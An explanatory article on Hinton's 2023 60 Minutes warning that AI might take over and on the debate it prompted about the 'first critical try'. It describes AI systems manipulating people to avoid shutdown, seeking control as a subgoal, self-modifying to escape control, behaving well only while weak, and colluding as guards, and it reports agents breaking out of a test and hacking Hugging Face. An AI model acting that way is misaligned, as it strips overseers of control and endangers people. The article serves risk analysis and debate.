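# Geoffrey Hinton on 60 Minutes: "We can't afford to get it wrong"

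## What did Hinton say, and in what setting?

Geoffrey Hinton is a British-Canadian computer scientist whose research on neural networks underlies most of today's artificial intelligence (AI). On 8 October 2023, the American television news programme *60 Minutes* broadcast an interview in which he told correspondent Scott Pelley that AI systems might one day take over from humanity, and that people "can't afford to get it wrong" with them. Hinton was 75 and had left Google that May.

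Late in the segment, according to CBS News' transcript, *"Godfather of Artificial Intelligence" Geoffrey Hinton on the promise, risks* (2023), Pelley asks for a path forward "that ensures safety". Hinton says he doesn't know, and that he "can't see a path that guarantees safety". He says people are entering a time of great uncertainty and dealing with things they have never dealt with before. He adds that "normally, the first time you deal with something totally novel", the result is a mistake, and that "we can't afford to get it wrong with these things."

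Pelley asks why not. "Well, because they might take over," Hinton says. Pelley asks whether he means from humanity, and Hinton says yes, "That's a possibility." Pelley then asks why the systems would want to, and Hinton does not quite answer. "I'm not saying it will happen," he says. He says it would be great if people could stop AI systems from ever wanting to take over, but it is not clear to him that they can.

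### The exact words

The original segment, broadcast in October 2023, ran for 13 minutes, according to CBS's *AI "might take over" one day if it isn't developed responsibly* (2023), and shared the programme with profiles of General Mark Milley and the sports agent Rich Paul. CBS showed it again on 16 June 2024, according to its episode guide. The transcript now online is marked as an updated version and appears to come from the repeat, since the narration refers to what the programme "first reported last year" and gives Hinton's age as 76. Its questions and answers are the same as those in Coconote's *Exploring AI with Jeffrey Hinton*, a machine transcript of the earlier video.

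A shortened version of the line leaves out "normally" and "with these things", and both cuts change the meaning. Hinton is saying that first attempts at anything new usually fail, but cutting "normally" turns this into a claim that they always fail, so the first attempt at AI will fail too. His "I'm not saying it will happen", a few seconds later, fits only the weaker claim.

Hinton's phrase "with these things" singles out AI as a case where learning from mistakes could do too much harm. People get most new things wrong at first, but they can recover, find out what failed, and build the next one better. Without the phrase, the sentence could be about any risky venture. Longer retellings can blur the exchange in other ways. Shen's *When the Machine Learns Too Well* keeps both qualifiers but runs the answers together, so that Pelley's question becomes a "Why?" that Hinton seems to ask himself.

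Hinton says that first attempts usually go wrong and that going wrong with AI might end in a takeover. He does not say in either version that humanity gets only one chance. That conclusion also requires the premise that nobody could recover from the first failure, which he does not state in the broadcast. Others have stated it and used it to make a stronger argument than the one he gave Pelley.

Takeover here means AI systems gaining control over humanity's future against its will. Hinton did not tell Pelley what would follow a takeover, but on the radio programme *As It Happens* he said that if advanced intelligence took over, "It would mean the end of people". Goodyear used the remark in the headline *The "godfather of AI" says he's worried about "the end of people"*.

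He also told Pelley that there may soon be "things more intelligent than us". At the extreme, such AI is usually called superintelligence, meaning that it is much more capable than people at nearly all intellectual work. Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in the campaign group ControlAI's *AI Industry Leaders*, defines it more strictly as a system that beats the best humans at everything while also being faster and cheaper. Hinton did not use the word "superintelligence" in the broadcast. He did not use "alignment" either, the field's name for making AI systems want and do what their developers and users intend, though stopping them "ever wanting to" take over is an alignment problem.

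### Hinton before the broadcast

Hinton began working on neural networks in the 1970s at the University of Edinburgh, where he hoped to simulate one on a computer to study the human brain. His PhD adviser told him to drop the idea before it ruined his career. At the time, most AI researchers treated intelligence as a matter of logic and explicit rules, and *New Heroes* (National Academies, 2026) describes Hinton's view as having been "close to scientific heresy".

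A neural network is software arranged in layers of simple units, joined by connections whose strengths can change. The broadcast explains how a network learns using the example of robots at a Google laboratory in London (not Hinton's project) that were not programmed to play football but learned to. After each attempt to score, a signal runs back down through the layers, strengthening the connections that led to a goal or weakening those that led to a failure. Hinton's research on backpropagation, the procedure that carries the signal back, helped show that such networks could learn.

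Recognition came late for Hinton. In 2012, he and two of his students, Alex Krizhevsky and Ilya Sutskever, built AlexNet, a network that broke previous records in image recognition. Google bought the company they had formed around it, and Hinton worked there for ten years. In 2019, he received the Turing Award, computing's most prestigious prize, with Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio. He won the Nobel Prize in Physics in 2024, after both broadcasts. He was half asleep in a California hotel room when he learned of it, according to the Nobel Prize's *Transcript from an interview with Geoffrey Hinton* (2024).

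Hinton had only recently become alarmed when he spoke to Pelley. On 25 March 2023, CBS aired an earlier interview with him, which Brook Silva-Braga had recorded in Toronto on 1 March, while Hinton still worked for Google. In CBS News' *"Godfather Of Artificial Intelligence" Weighs In* (2023), Hinton said that until recently he had expected general-purpose AI in 20 to 50 years, but now thought it might take 20 years or less. Silva-Braga asked how likely AI was to wipe out humanity, and whether anyone could put a number on it. Hinton joked that the number was between 0 and 100 per cent, then said that outcome was "not inconceivable" and would say no more.

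After saying it was "not inconceivable" that AI could wipe out humanity, Hinton added that sensible people would try to develop it so that it did not, and that he worried about a political system in which everybody had to be sensible. Shortly before, he had said that Vladimir Putin would use autonomous lethal weapons right away if he had them. News articles often repeated "not inconceivable" without any of this context. His full answer was at least as much about governments as about machines. It was also noticeably calmer than what he told Pelley seven months later, when he worried about the goals the systems themselves might develop.

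In between, he left Google. *The New York Times* reported it under the headline "The Godfather of A.I. Leaves Google and Warns of Danger Ahead", according to an excerpt from a book by Robert Wright in Fortune (2026). Hinton wanted to speak more freely than an employee could. "As long as I'm paid by Google, I can't do that," he said, according to Fortune (2023). Fortune also reported him as saying that he had "suddenly switched" his views on whether AI would become more intelligent than people. According to MIT Sloan, he said that Google had done nothing wrong, and that competition between companies, and between countries such as the United States and China, made the development of this technology inevitable. He saw one hopeful sign in the fact that everyone faces the same risk, since an AI takeover would be bad for everyone.

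Later that month, on 30 May 2023, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit research and advocacy group, published its *Statement on AI Risk*, a single sentence for experts and public figures to sign. It says that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside risks such as pandemics and nuclear war. Hinton is the first signatory listed, ahead of Bengio and the heads of Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic. The statement doesn't estimate the probability of extinction or explain how it would happen. Hinton's concern was already public by October, when he gave some of his reasons to a television audience in the interview with Pelley.

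### The claims behind the line

Hinton expects trouble on the first attempt because developers do not understand what they are making. He thinks the trouble might be too serious to risk because the systems may be able to resist correction. Both points come up earlier in the interview.

When Pelley objects that people designed these systems, Hinton disagrees. He says people designed the learning algorithm, which he compares to designing the principle of evolution. When that algorithm interacts with data, it produces complicated networks that are good at doing things, but he says nobody really understands exactly how they do them. Researchers have "a very good idea of sort of roughly what it's doing", he says, but once a network gets really complicated, they know no more about its workings than about what is going on in Pelley's brain. This is the least speculative of his claims, since it concerns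 systems that already existed in 2023. It matters a good deal to the line "We can't afford to get it wrong", because an engineer who can't read a design can't check it for faults before switching the system on, and has to learn from how it behaves.

Pelley asks about AI systems that write and execute their own computer code. Hinton calls this a serious worry because they might escape control "by writing their own computer code to modify themselves", but he gives no example and no further mechanism. Pelley then suggests turning the systems off if they become malevolent. Hinton replies that they will be able to manipulate people. He says they will have learned from every novel ever written, from Machiavelli and from "all the political connivances", and will be very good at convincing the people who could turn them off.

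Hinton had given that answer in May at a conference at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, where he said that even AI systems unable to pull levers themselves "can certainly get us to pull levers" (Fortune, 2023). His warning that "we can't afford to get it wrong" depends largely on this answer. If people could always switch off a bad system in time, they could recover from early failures, as with other new technologies. Hinton supports the claim only by pointing to what the systems read. Reading Machiavelli might help a system manipulate people, but it doesn't establish that the system could persuade operators who were expecting manipulation.

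How well it could do so depends on how intelligent it gets. Hinton says that in five years, around late 2028, AI "may well be able to reason better than us". He also compares how chatbots and people learn. The biggest chatbots of 2023 had about a trillion connections, against about 100 trillion in a human brain, yet a chatbot knew far more than any one person. That suggests to him that it has "a much better way of getting knowledge into those connections". The inference is reasonable for storage but weaker for learning in general, because a chatbot trains on vastly more text than anybody could read in a lifetime, and a person often needs far fewer examples to pick up something new.

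For evidence that the systems understand, he offered a riddle about house painting, which he typed into GPT-4, then OpenAI's leading model. The rooms in his house are white, blue or yellow, and yellow paint fades to white within a year. He wants every room white in two years' time. What should he do? GPT-4 began to answer within a second. The blue rooms need repainting, it advised, and the yellow ones do not, because they will have faded to white before the deadline. It also warned that painting the yellow rooms white would waste resources and that the colour might be off once the yellow faded. "Oh! I didn't even think of that!" said Hinton. (The second warning is a slightly odd one, since a coat of white would cover the yellow.)

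To answer correctly, the model had to compare a one-year fade with a two-year deadline and see that some rooms were best left alone, which takes more than recalling a fact about paint. Hinton concluded that it "definitely understands". He also argues more generally that chatbots do only predict the next word, as sceptics say, but that a system has to understand the sentence to predict the next word really accurately. One riddle can't settle what understanding is, but the warning about takeover hardly depends on that question. It depends on whether systems can plan, and the model did a small amount of planning to solve the riddle.

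The broadcast never explains why an AI system would want control. Hinton explained this a month later in a *New Yorker* interview with Rothman (2023), *Why the Godfather of A.I. Fears What He's Built*. He said that a system with a goal will set itself subgoals, the intermediate steps towards it, and that one subgoal, "get more control", helps with almost any goal. On this account, an AI system could want control without malice or a taste for power, because more control would make its task easier. He told Rothman that the research question was how to prevent it from ever wanting control, and that nobody knew the answer. *'Godfather of AI' explains how humanity could end* (Ma, 2026) reports that he was still explaining the danger through subgoals in September 2026.

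### The rest of the interview

Hinton named unemployment as a risk before he named takeover. When Pelley asked what the risks were, he began with a whole class of people out of work and "not valued much" because machines now do what they used to do. The narration adds fake news, unintended bias in employment and policing, and autonomous battlefield robots. The interview covered the benefits before the risks, especially the benefits in health care. Hinton said AI was already comparable with radiologists at understanding medical images and was already designing drugs. He called this an area where it was "almost entirely" going to do good, and told Pelley he had no regrets about his work.

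Viewers hear Hinton's recommendations in Pelley's narration, not from Hinton himself. According to Pelley, Hinton wants researchers to start experimenting now to learn how AI works, governments to regulate it, and countries to agree on a treaty against military robots. None of these is a call to stop building AI. *The risks and promise of artificial intelligence*, a CBS News article published alongside the segment, quotes Hinton saying people should feel "quite a lot of awe" and "a little tiny bit of dread", which is milder than "We can't afford to get it wrong" sounds on its own.

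In his narration, Pelley then turns to Robert Oppenheimer, who led the making of the atomic bomb and later spoke out against the hydrogen bomb. Pelley says Oppenheimer changed the world and then "found the world beyond his control". The comparison fits Hinton's biography better than his advice, because Oppenheimer opposed a particular weapon, while Hinton says only that humanity may look back on this as a turning point, when it had to decide whether to develop AI further and how to protect itself if it did. Hinton says his main message is that "there's enormous uncertainty about what's gonna happen next".

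In the video's title, CBS wrote that AI might take over "if it isn't developed responsibly". The network added that condition, which makes the title more reassuring than what Hinton said. He had told Pelley that he could see no path that guaranteed safety, and he made no exception for responsible developers.

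## How has the line been repeated, and what did critics answer?

Most early coverage of the interview left the line out. CBS put "might take over" in its video title, and the summary for CBS News' *Geoffrey Hinton*, a later re-release from the *60 Minutes* archive, uses the phrase "no guaranteed path to safety". U of T News, published by Hinton's own university, chose a different phrase for its headline, *Humanity is at a 'turning point' with AI* (2023). Hogg's *Rogue AI will learn to 'manipulate people'* (2023), published in Fortune two days after the broadcast, paraphrases the answers on either side of the line but omits the line itself. It also says Hinton doubted that "robots" could be stopped from wanting to take over, though Hinton was talking about AI systems in general.

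The companion article from CBS News is the exception. It ends with the line, including "normally" and "with these things". But the writer moved the exchange about takeover, which explains the warning, close to the top and left out Pelley's "why?". As a result, "I'm not saying it will happen" appears many paragraphs before the line, while in the broadcast it comes seconds after.

A year later, two days after Hinton's Nobel Prize, a profile in Fortune quoted him saying that he could see no path that guarantees safety and that people were entering "a period of great uncertainty". The quotation ends one sentence before the line, so it omits his reason for expecting the first attempt to go badly.

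Essayists, like Shen, have tended to do the opposite and run Hinton's remarks together. Tarmac Life's *AI Godfather's Terrifying Warning* joins the line to "because they might take over" with an ellipsis, leaving Pelley out. That is fair to what Hinton meant, since takeover was the reason he gave. The rest of the headline, "We've Built Our Successors and Can't Turn Them Off", is less fair, because Hinton had told Pelley that the systems would be good at talking people out of turning them off.

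Neither essay concludes that humanity gets only one try. Shen takes Hinton to be asking for more research, and quotes another interview in which he says developers should do "lots of little experiments" on a system before it gets out of control. By Shen's account, Hinton wants close to half of all effort to go into such work, whereas 99 per cent now goes into building the models. Tarmac Life follows Hinton's calls for regulation and a treaty on military robots.

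The stronger reading is the one-shot argument, which says that AI able to take over must be safe at the first attempt because nobody could try again after a failure. Hinton's line would make a good epigraph for this argument, but a limited search for the wording turned it up only in journalism and commentary. The search turned up no leading proponent of the argument who relies on the line, though a book, a campaign leaflet or testimony to a legislature may do so.

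### Marcus and Downes

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, had been arguing with Hinton about neural networks for about thirty years when the interview aired. He published the transcript with his own answers added, as if he had taken part in the interview. Stephen Downes, a Canadian researcher in online learning, liked the idea and copied it. On 11 October 2023 he answered both men in *What was Gary Marcus thinking, in that interview with Geoff Hinton?* (Downes, 2023), which reproduces Marcus's replies.

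Marcus responds to the line with "Absolutely, 100% agree." He can't see a way to guarantee safety either, and he thinks rushing ahead adds to the risk. But he rejects much of what leads up to the line, and he does not think the systems are intelligent or understand what they produce. He cites mistakes chatbots were making that autumn. One had invented a vote that made Liz Cheney Speaker of the House of Representatives. Others could learn that Tom Cruise was Mary Pfeiffer's son and fail to work out that she was his mother. He accuses Pelley and Hinton of confirmation bias because they show the model solving the house-painting riddle but don't show any of the puzzles it gets wrong.

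Hinton's argument that accurate prediction requires understanding doesn't persuade him. With a large enough database, Marcus says, a program could do "a half decent job" by finding the most similar sentence and copying what came next. He concedes that language models do more than this. Downes replies that they do a great deal more, and that people make mistakes too without anyone denying that they understand things. He also suspects that the two men mean different things by the word. Marcus wants a system that gets facts right and reasons reliably, while Hinton, on Downes's reading, means one that processes information in broadly the way people do. (His own cat, Downes says, understands a lot and reasons badly.)

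Hinton later answered Marcus about understanding, not about the line. In a talk in Toronto, he said that chatbots' false statements are confabulations and that people confabulate all the time. Marcus called Hinton's attack misguided in *Deconstructing Geoffrey Hinton's weakest argument*.

Much of this dispute doesn't have to be settled for Hinton's warning to stand. Marcus, though sceptical about machine intelligence, says Hinton is "totally right" that AI systems will manipulate people, because a system can repeat the right bits of Machiavelli without understanding them. He adds that AI might escape control because it is smarter than people or simply because it doesn't know what it is doing. He and Hinton agree that "we can't afford to get it wrong", but they disagree about what is most likely to go wrong. Marcus worries much more about people misusing AI than about AI wanting to take over,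 although he says nobody can fully rule out a takeover.

Downes is the only one of the three to question the line. "Well, we can get some things wrong," he says. It hardly matters if ChatGPT misnames the Speaker of the House, but it matters a lot if it starts a nuclear war. The first failure is survivable, meaning people can learn from it and try again. This reply slightly misses Hinton's point, since Hinton says within seconds that he has takeover in mind. But it is a good reply to the shortened quotation, which seems to forbid every kind of error.

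Downes makes a more serious objection at the start, when Hinton says that humanity does not know what it is doing. Downes answers that this is normal and that "The real question is, can we adapt?" People have usually learned to live with new technology by muddling through. Hinton would have to explain why that fails this time, and his reason is takeover, after which people might no longer be able to adapt. The disagreement is therefore about how likely takeover is, and Downes doesn't expect it. He also points out that "standing pat" has risks too, which Hinton's line leaves out.

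One reader commenting under Marcus's post disputed the other half of the line, the claim of novelty. The reader argued that true AI will work on the same principles as natural intelligence, which people have plenty of experience with, and that it will harm humanity only if someone gives it the motivation. Hinton has a reasonable answer to the first point, because models can share knowledge in a way no human rival has been able to. In 2023 remarks quoted in the Fortune profile, he said that whenever one model learns something, "all the others know it", whereas one person can teach another only slowly. The second point conflicts with his account of subgoals, in which a system could come to seek control without anyone intending it.

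### "Humanity never gets anything right the first time"

CBS repeated the segment on 16 June 2024, and six days later the blog *Ethics Alarms* quoted the line in full and mocked it. The blogger complained that Hinton wants people to foresee every danger of a new technology and make no mistakes, "for the first time in the history of mankind", and replied that "Humanity never gets anything right the first time, literally never." The blogger recommended that Hinton watch *Jurassic Park* and *The Terminator*, and also had little faith in the treaty on military robots, given how nations and their leaders treat treaties.

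The blogger accepts Hinton's premise and even strengthens it, replacing "normally" with "never", but questions whether his advice is useful. If first attempts always fail, telling people "we can't afford to get it wrong" gives them nothing to do. A more natural conclusion would be not to build the thing at all, and the blogger is exasperated that Hinton takes pride in his work and thinks the risks are worth running.

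That complaint is unfair to Hinton in one respect. He never told Pelley in the broadcast that people could get it right the first time, and he said he didn't know of a safe path. But the complaint does identify something missing, because the line on its own describes a problem and contains no recommendation.

Eight days before the blog post, Hinton had recommended running "lots of empirical experiments when it's slightly less smart than us", while people still have a chance of staying in control, according to BNN Bloomberg's *50 50 chance that AI outsmarts humanity Geoffrey Hinton says* (2024). People would then not have to get it right the first time, because they would make their early mistakes on systems too weak to take over. He doubted that companies would choose safety over profit on their own, and said that only governments were powerful enough to slow them down. The advice answers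 Ethics Alarms only if lessons from the weaker systems still hold for the stronger ones.

### The radiology forecast

Other critics attack Hinton's record instead of the line. In 2016 he said it was "quite obvious that we should stop training radiologists", because deep learning (the training of neural networks with many layers) was improving so fast. Marcus brings this up twice in his annotated transcript. He says that seven years later, machines had not replaced a single radiologist. When Hinton praises AI's reading of medical images, Marcus begs Pelley to hold him to account. Downes is more forgiving, and blames the economics of American health care, which he says nobody else understands either. He notes that US regulators had cleared almost 400 radiology algorithms by January 2023.

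Dans (2026) reports in *Geoffrey Hinton Could Perhaps Be Right About AI… but Wrong About Radiologists* that demand for radiologists has risen by 26 per cent in the ten years since the forecast, and that nearly all radiologists use AI daily. Hinton has partly conceded the point. According to Stellar Moments' *Geoffrey Hinton* (2026), he told the BBC's *Newsnight* in January 2026 that he had expected AI to be reading every scan by about 2021, and that he had misjudged the time needed by "a factor of two or so", perhaps three. That would put the date between about 2026 and 2031.

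Hinton has conceded that he got the date wrong, but not that his advice to stop training radiologists was wrong. Even if AI reads every scan by 2031, a country that had stopped training radiologists in 2016 would have been short of them for years. Cantrill (2026) argues in *Fool's Expertise* that Hinton went wrong because he did not know that radiologists do much more than interpret images. Cantrill's larger complaint is that Hinton's claims about AI risk likewise go far beyond his expertise. However, Cantrill overstates the original forecast as a prediction that radiology would "cease to exist by 2021".

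### Huang's attack and Hinton's answer

By September 2026, citing the example of radiologists had become a standard reply to warnings about AI. Bolt (2026) used it in *The 'Godfather of AI' Was Wrong About What AI Would Do*, published on the conservative site Townhall on 10 September. Two weeks later, Jensen Huang raised the same example on Ezra Klein's *New York Times* podcast. Huang runs Nvidia, which sells the chips most AI companies depend on, so he has a large commercial interest in how the public feels about AI.

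Klein had asked Huang about Hinton's estimate of the chance of catastrophe, usually given as 10 to 20 per cent. Huang said that the figure was "not grounded on science" and that "Just because it comes from a scientist doesn't make it scientific" (Scribner, 2026, *Enough predictions*). He called it irresponsible and cited the advice about radiologists as a failed prediction (Dina, 2026, *'Don't ship the product'*). According to a Chinese report on the podcast (董, *黄仁勋：AI"末日论"太过火*), Huang explained that the prediction failed because AI took over a task but left the purpose of the job intact. He said radiologists handled cases faster, hospitals earned more, and demand for radiologists rose.

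Huang also said that all of Hinton's predictions had been wrong, but Hinton correctly insisted for decades, against most of his field, that neural networks would work. The two men disagree less about the number than they seem to. Scribner points out that Hinton had told CNN in August that estimates like his were a "wild guess", because there isn't enough evidence to calculate a precise probability.

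Hinton replied in a *Guardian* interview on 13 October. *'We're creating alien beings'* (Constantin, 2026) reports him as saying that he was not predicting anything specific, only pointing to a serious risk, and that nobody would board a bus after hearing that it had a 10 per cent chance of crashing. The comparison works against anyone who demands a precise figure before taking precautions, since a passenger would stay off at 5 per cent too. It works less well against Huang's complaint, because a passenger who learned that the 10 per cent was a guess would want to know its basis.

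Hinton also said, "If it takes over, you don't get a second chance," which he had not told Pelley in 2023. He was now explicit that a takeover would be irreversible, which the original line only implied, though his claim was still conditional.

Huang's answer to the problem of first attempts is that a company should not ship a product it can't control. If laboratories can't contain their experiments, he said, "we have to shut the labs down". In practice this is stricter than much of what Hinton recommends. But Huang's rule relies on tests to reveal the danger safely, and the incident Huang and Klein were discussing began in a test, when OpenAI's agents broke out of their test environment and hacked into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Huang blamed poor isolation and a failure to tell the software which methods were off limits, both of which he regards as engineering problems.

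The radiology forecast is good evidence against trusting Hinton's dates, but the line contains no date. He also said on *Newsnight* that ten years earlier he would have laughed at the idea of an AI that could answer any question like a not very good expert. So in 2016 he expected too much of AI in hospitals but much too little of it elsewhere. These mistakes give no particular reason to think dangerous systems will arrive later than he fears.

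Cantrill's criticism is stronger. Hinton knew what the networks could do with an image but misjudged what would follow in a hospital. Whether AI takes over also depends on more than how clever a system is, including computer security, institutions and how easily people can be fooled, and Hinton has no special expertise in any of these. This is a reason to give less weight to his claim that "they might take over", and even less to any percentage he attaches to it.

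If anything, Hinton's forecast about radiologists is an example of how people usually get new things wrong at first, since one of the people who knew the technology best was "quite obviously" sure of something that turned out to be false. The forecast did little harm because hospitals kept employing radiologists and had ten years to find out that he was mistaken.

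## Does the line show that humanity gets only one attempt?

Hinton's line does not show this on its own, but it supplies about half of an argument that would. Set out in steps, the one-shot argument runs like this:

1. People normally get a totally novel thing wrong the first time.
2. AI more capable than people is totally novel.
3. A failure with such AI could be irreversible, because a takeover would leave nobody able to try again.
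4. So the first attempt must not fail.

Hinton gave Pelley the first two steps almost word for word, but only half of the third. He said the systems might take over, and the one-shot argument adds that the damage would be permanent. The argument also assumes, less obviously, that the first AI able to take over counts as a first attempt. People will have built many weaker systems by then, and if those count as practice, the first attempt happened years ago.

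The conclusion follows from irreversibility alone, because people must avoid a final failure however rare such failures are. The claim about first attempts makes the conclusion frightening. In *On “first critical tries” in AI alignment*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith (2024) illustrates this with a bottle of water. Anyone who takes a sip is betting that the water isn't poisoned and couldn't learn from being wrong, but nobody worries because poison is so unlikely. An existential risk, one that could end humanity or permanently ruin its future, by definition rules out learning from that failure. This is worrying only if failure is reasonably likely, so a lot depends on whether first attempts "normally" fail, as Hinton claims.

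Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute and one of the best-known pessimists about AI, argued in "AGI Ruin: A List of Lethalities" in June 2022, sixteen months before CBS aired the interview, that people have to get alignment right on the "first critical try", because a failure at a dangerous level of intelligence would kill everyone. The first critical try is the first time people run an AI system that could take over if it tried, so their safety depends on it not wanting to. Yudkowsky thought most of the danger came from having only one try. He expected that people with unlimited retries would work out within a century which ideas were any good.

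### How often do first attempts fail?

Rockets are a good place to check because people count launches carefully and nobody can fully test a rocket without flying it. In March 2025, a German rocket fell into the sea off Norway about half a minute into its first flight. Slingshot's *ISAR Spectrum maiden failure* suggests that this was fairly ordinary, since 18 of the 40 new rockets first flown since 2010 had failed on their first flight. An earlier count in The Space Review, from March 2006, was similar, with slightly more than half of new rockets succeeding. It was made after people excused the crash of SpaceX's Falcon 1 on the grounds that most new rockets fail.

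Cross and Vesely (2018), in *Synthesizing a New Launch Vehicle Failure Probability Based on Historical Flight Data*, found a far lower failure rate by choosing a different group. They counted only rockets from builders that already had at least five successful launches, and they included existing rockets with a major change, such as a new engine. They also pooled first and second flights.

| Flights counted | Failures | Failure rate |
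|---|---|---|
| First orbital attempt of each rocket family, to March 2006 | 21 of 48 (plus 2 partial successes) | 44% |
| New rockets since 2010, first flight | 18 of 40 | 45% |
| New rockets since 2010, second flight | 7 of 26 | 27% |
| New rockets since 2010, third flight | 1 of 18 | 6% |
| Experienced builders' new or modified rockets, 1980–2017, first two flights | 15 of 151 | 10% |

The steep fall after the first flight happens partly because builders learn and partly because some give up. At least four of the rockets, including RS-1 and Terran 1, failed on their first flight and have no second one on the list.

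"Normally" is therefore slightly too strong for new rockets in general and much too strong for those from experienced builders. It is hard to say which group AI belongs with. A company releasing its tenth model resembles an experienced builder altering a proven design. But a system that can outthink its testers is a bigger change than a new engine, so it may be closer to a rocket built from scratch, or unlike any rocket yet launched. Rocket enthusiasts had the same argument in 2006, when a reply in The Space Review distinguished new designs from those with "easily traceable pedigrees".

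Rocket builders can also try again after losing a rocket. They would presumably test for longer if they couldn't, so launch records may overstate how often people fail when failure would be final. On the other hand, Cross and Vesely found that new rockets had failed much more often than formal risk assessments predicted. For these assessments, engineers typically model a mature rocket, after testing and earlier flights have exposed many of its faults. This supports Hinton, because it means experts tend to underestimate how much can go wrong with something new, even when they set out to measure it.

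Carlsmith uses the moon landing as an example of people getting something complicated right the first time. He says people generally manage this by practising where less is at stake, in conditions similar enough to teach them what they need. Two months before the landing, for instance, the crew of Apollo 10 flew a lunar module to within about 15 kilometres of the surface and back. The example is reassuring about AI only if developers can rehearse similarly, and Carlsmith thinks doubt about whether they can is central to the worry.

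Nobody could rehearse the first atomic bomb test. In 1942, the physicist Edward Teller suggested that a bomb might heat the air enough to fuse nitrogen nuclei and set off a chain reaction through the atmosphere. Wiescher and Langanke (2024), in *Manhattan Project astrophysics*, report that Hans Bethe, who led the theory division at Los Alamos, estimated that the bomb would not produce enough heat or pressure. But nobody had measured how readily nitrogen nuclei fuse, so on their account the physicists could not call ignition impossible when they carried out the Trinity test in July 1945.

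Other accounts describe the physicists as more certain. According to *Thirty Minutes Before the Dawn* (2021), Emil Konopinski had already demonstrated that ignition could not happen, and Enrico Fermi was joking when he took bets on whether the test would destroy the world. Discover's *The Fear of Setting the Planet on Fire with a Nuclear Weapon* cites a 1991 interview in which Bethe gave a similar account.

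Konopinski, Teller and Cloyd Marvin wrote up the calculation in 1946. They found that burning air would always lose energy as radiation faster than fusion could replace it, so the reaction would die out. Lacking measurements, they assumed that nitrogen fuses more readily than it does, which overstated the danger. Experiments at Oak Ridge later confirmed that the assumed rate was too high. They still left open a "distant probability" that the reaction might spread in some more complicated way, as *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes* notes, and they recommended further work.

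The Trinity test was a first attempt at something entirely new, and it didn't ignite the atmosphere, a conceivable failure that nobody could have undone. But the physicists knew the laws governing heat and nuclei well enough to calculate the danger. AI developers have no comparable calculation, partly because, as Hinton complains, nobody really understands how the networks work. Even the bomb designers' predictions were sometimes wrong. They expected the Castle Bravo test of 1954 to yield 6 megatons, but it yielded 15, according to Nielsen (2026) in *Which Future?*, and the fallout seriously irradiated more than a thousand people.

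### Would the first failure be final?

A failure is final only if the AI involved can actually take over. Carlsmith calls that ability a decisive strategic advantage, which an AI system or a group of them has if it could disempower humanity by trying. Once some AI has it, people's safety depends on what the AI chooses to do, since they could no longer stop it. Carlsmith distinguishes four types, which differ in how many AI agents (systems that pursue goals on their own) it would take:

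- Unilateral: one agent could take over without help from any other. For example, it might copy and improve itself faster than anyone could respond.
- Coordination: several agents could take over by working together, as when the AI guarding a computer network sides with the AI attacking it.
- Short-term correlation: many agents could overwhelm humanity by seeking power at around the same time, without any agreement between them, perhaps because a war had weakened governments.
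- Long-term correlation: the same could happen over a longer period. One agent escapes from a laboratory and spreads, another does so in a different country months later, and people fail to contain either.

Carlsmith thinks people might be able to avoid the unilateral type altogether, and should try to. They would have to keep the rest of the world strong enough to defeat any single system, by spreading power widely and improving defences as fast as AI improves. A rogue system would then lose, and humanity would survive its attempt. The plan could fail if one system pulled far ahead very quickly, for example by improving itself.

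But many of the defenders would probably be AI systems too. Stopping a superintelligent hacker may take a superintelligent guard, and enough guards and hackers acting together could take over even if none of them could do it alone. Carlsmith expects this situation to arise eventually if development continues unabated. People could delay it by denying agents private communication channels, or by relying more on defensive tools that are not agents. So they may be able to influence when the first critical try comes and what form it takes, but they probably can't avoid it for ever while they keep building more powerful agents.

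There may also be more than one critical try. Carlsmith points out that people won't necessarily know when the first is happening, and that others may follow it, because somebody may build a still more powerful system that also has to be safe. Ten critical tries with an independent 2 per cent risk each would add up to a risk of about 18 per cent, so the one-shot argument is slightly too optimistic in this respect.

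### Can people learn enough beforehand?

Most of the researchers in this dispute accept that there will be at least one critical try, but they disagree about how much people can learn before it. In a 2022 reply to Yudkowsky's list, Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI with human feedback, accused him of sliding from the claim that people must get alignment right on the first critical try to the claim that they can't learn anything about it from earlier failures. Christiano expected trial and error on weaker systems to teach people a lot. Sam Marks, then a graduate student in mathematics, also thought that Yudkowsky played down trial and error. Marks argued that AI systems might try to deceive people before they were any good at it, which would give people some chances to study the problem and try again.

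In *Irretrievability; or, Murphy’s Curse of Oneshotness upon ASI* (artificial superintelligence), Yudkowsky (2026) argues that people may learn a great deal from earlier AI and still not enough. He denies ever telling them to learn nothing from it. His example is NASA's Mars Observer, launched in 1992, when he writes that humanity "had not learned enough" from earlier probes. NASA had the experience of those probes, test chambers on Earth and an excellent grasp of the physics, but it lost contact with Mars Observer three days before the probe was due to enter orbit around Mars. The best guess is that fuel and oxidiser vapours had leaked into the feed lines over eleven months in zero gravity, which no test on Earth had reproduced.

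He also describes how a way of correcting mistakes can itself fail. NASA built the Viking 1 lander to accept software updates by radio. In 1982, an update meant to protect its battery overwrote the software that pointed its antenna, so the lander could receive no further corrections. Likewise, being able to retrain an AI system or switch it off helps only while that ability survives the failure. But Viking 1 had worked on Mars for six years by then, so it is an odd example of single attempts going badly.

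Yudkowsky's third case is the Maginot Line, the fortifications that France built after the First World War. Germany attacked through the Ardennes forest, where the defences had a gap, and France had no chance to rebuild them. Germany's attack was also a single attempt, and it succeeded. The three cases show that serious people can prepare carefully and still fail. Yudkowsky chose them to illustrate failure, so they can't show how often this happens.

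His argument specifically about AI is better. People can safely experiment only on AI that is too weak to take over, and such AI will conclude that it is too weak if it reasons correctly. Lending someone ten dollars doesn't show whether you can trust them with a billion, because they can tell which sum is worth stealing. Likewise, a weak system might behave well because it is trustworthy, or only because it has nothing to gain yet from misbehaving.

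Kraus (2025), in *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions*, questions whether there would be a clean break between AI weak enough to study and AI so powerful that there is no going back. If abilities grow gradually, he argues, developers could use each generation to make the next one safer, and their methods could keep working. Kraus is right that a sudden jump in ability is far from certain, but the problem of the ten-dollar loan doesn't require one. Even if AI improves smoothly, an agent that wants control may at some point see that it would probably win, and its behaviour could then change abruptly.

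Marks restated his view in a comment under Yudkowsky's post. He accepts that there will be critical tries, and thinks that work with weaker AI can substantially reduce the chance of catastrophe. How much it helps depends on how long people have with the weaker systems, how well they use the time, and how similar those systems are to the stronger ones. He calls his disagreement with Yudkowsky quantitative, and says the post does not change it.

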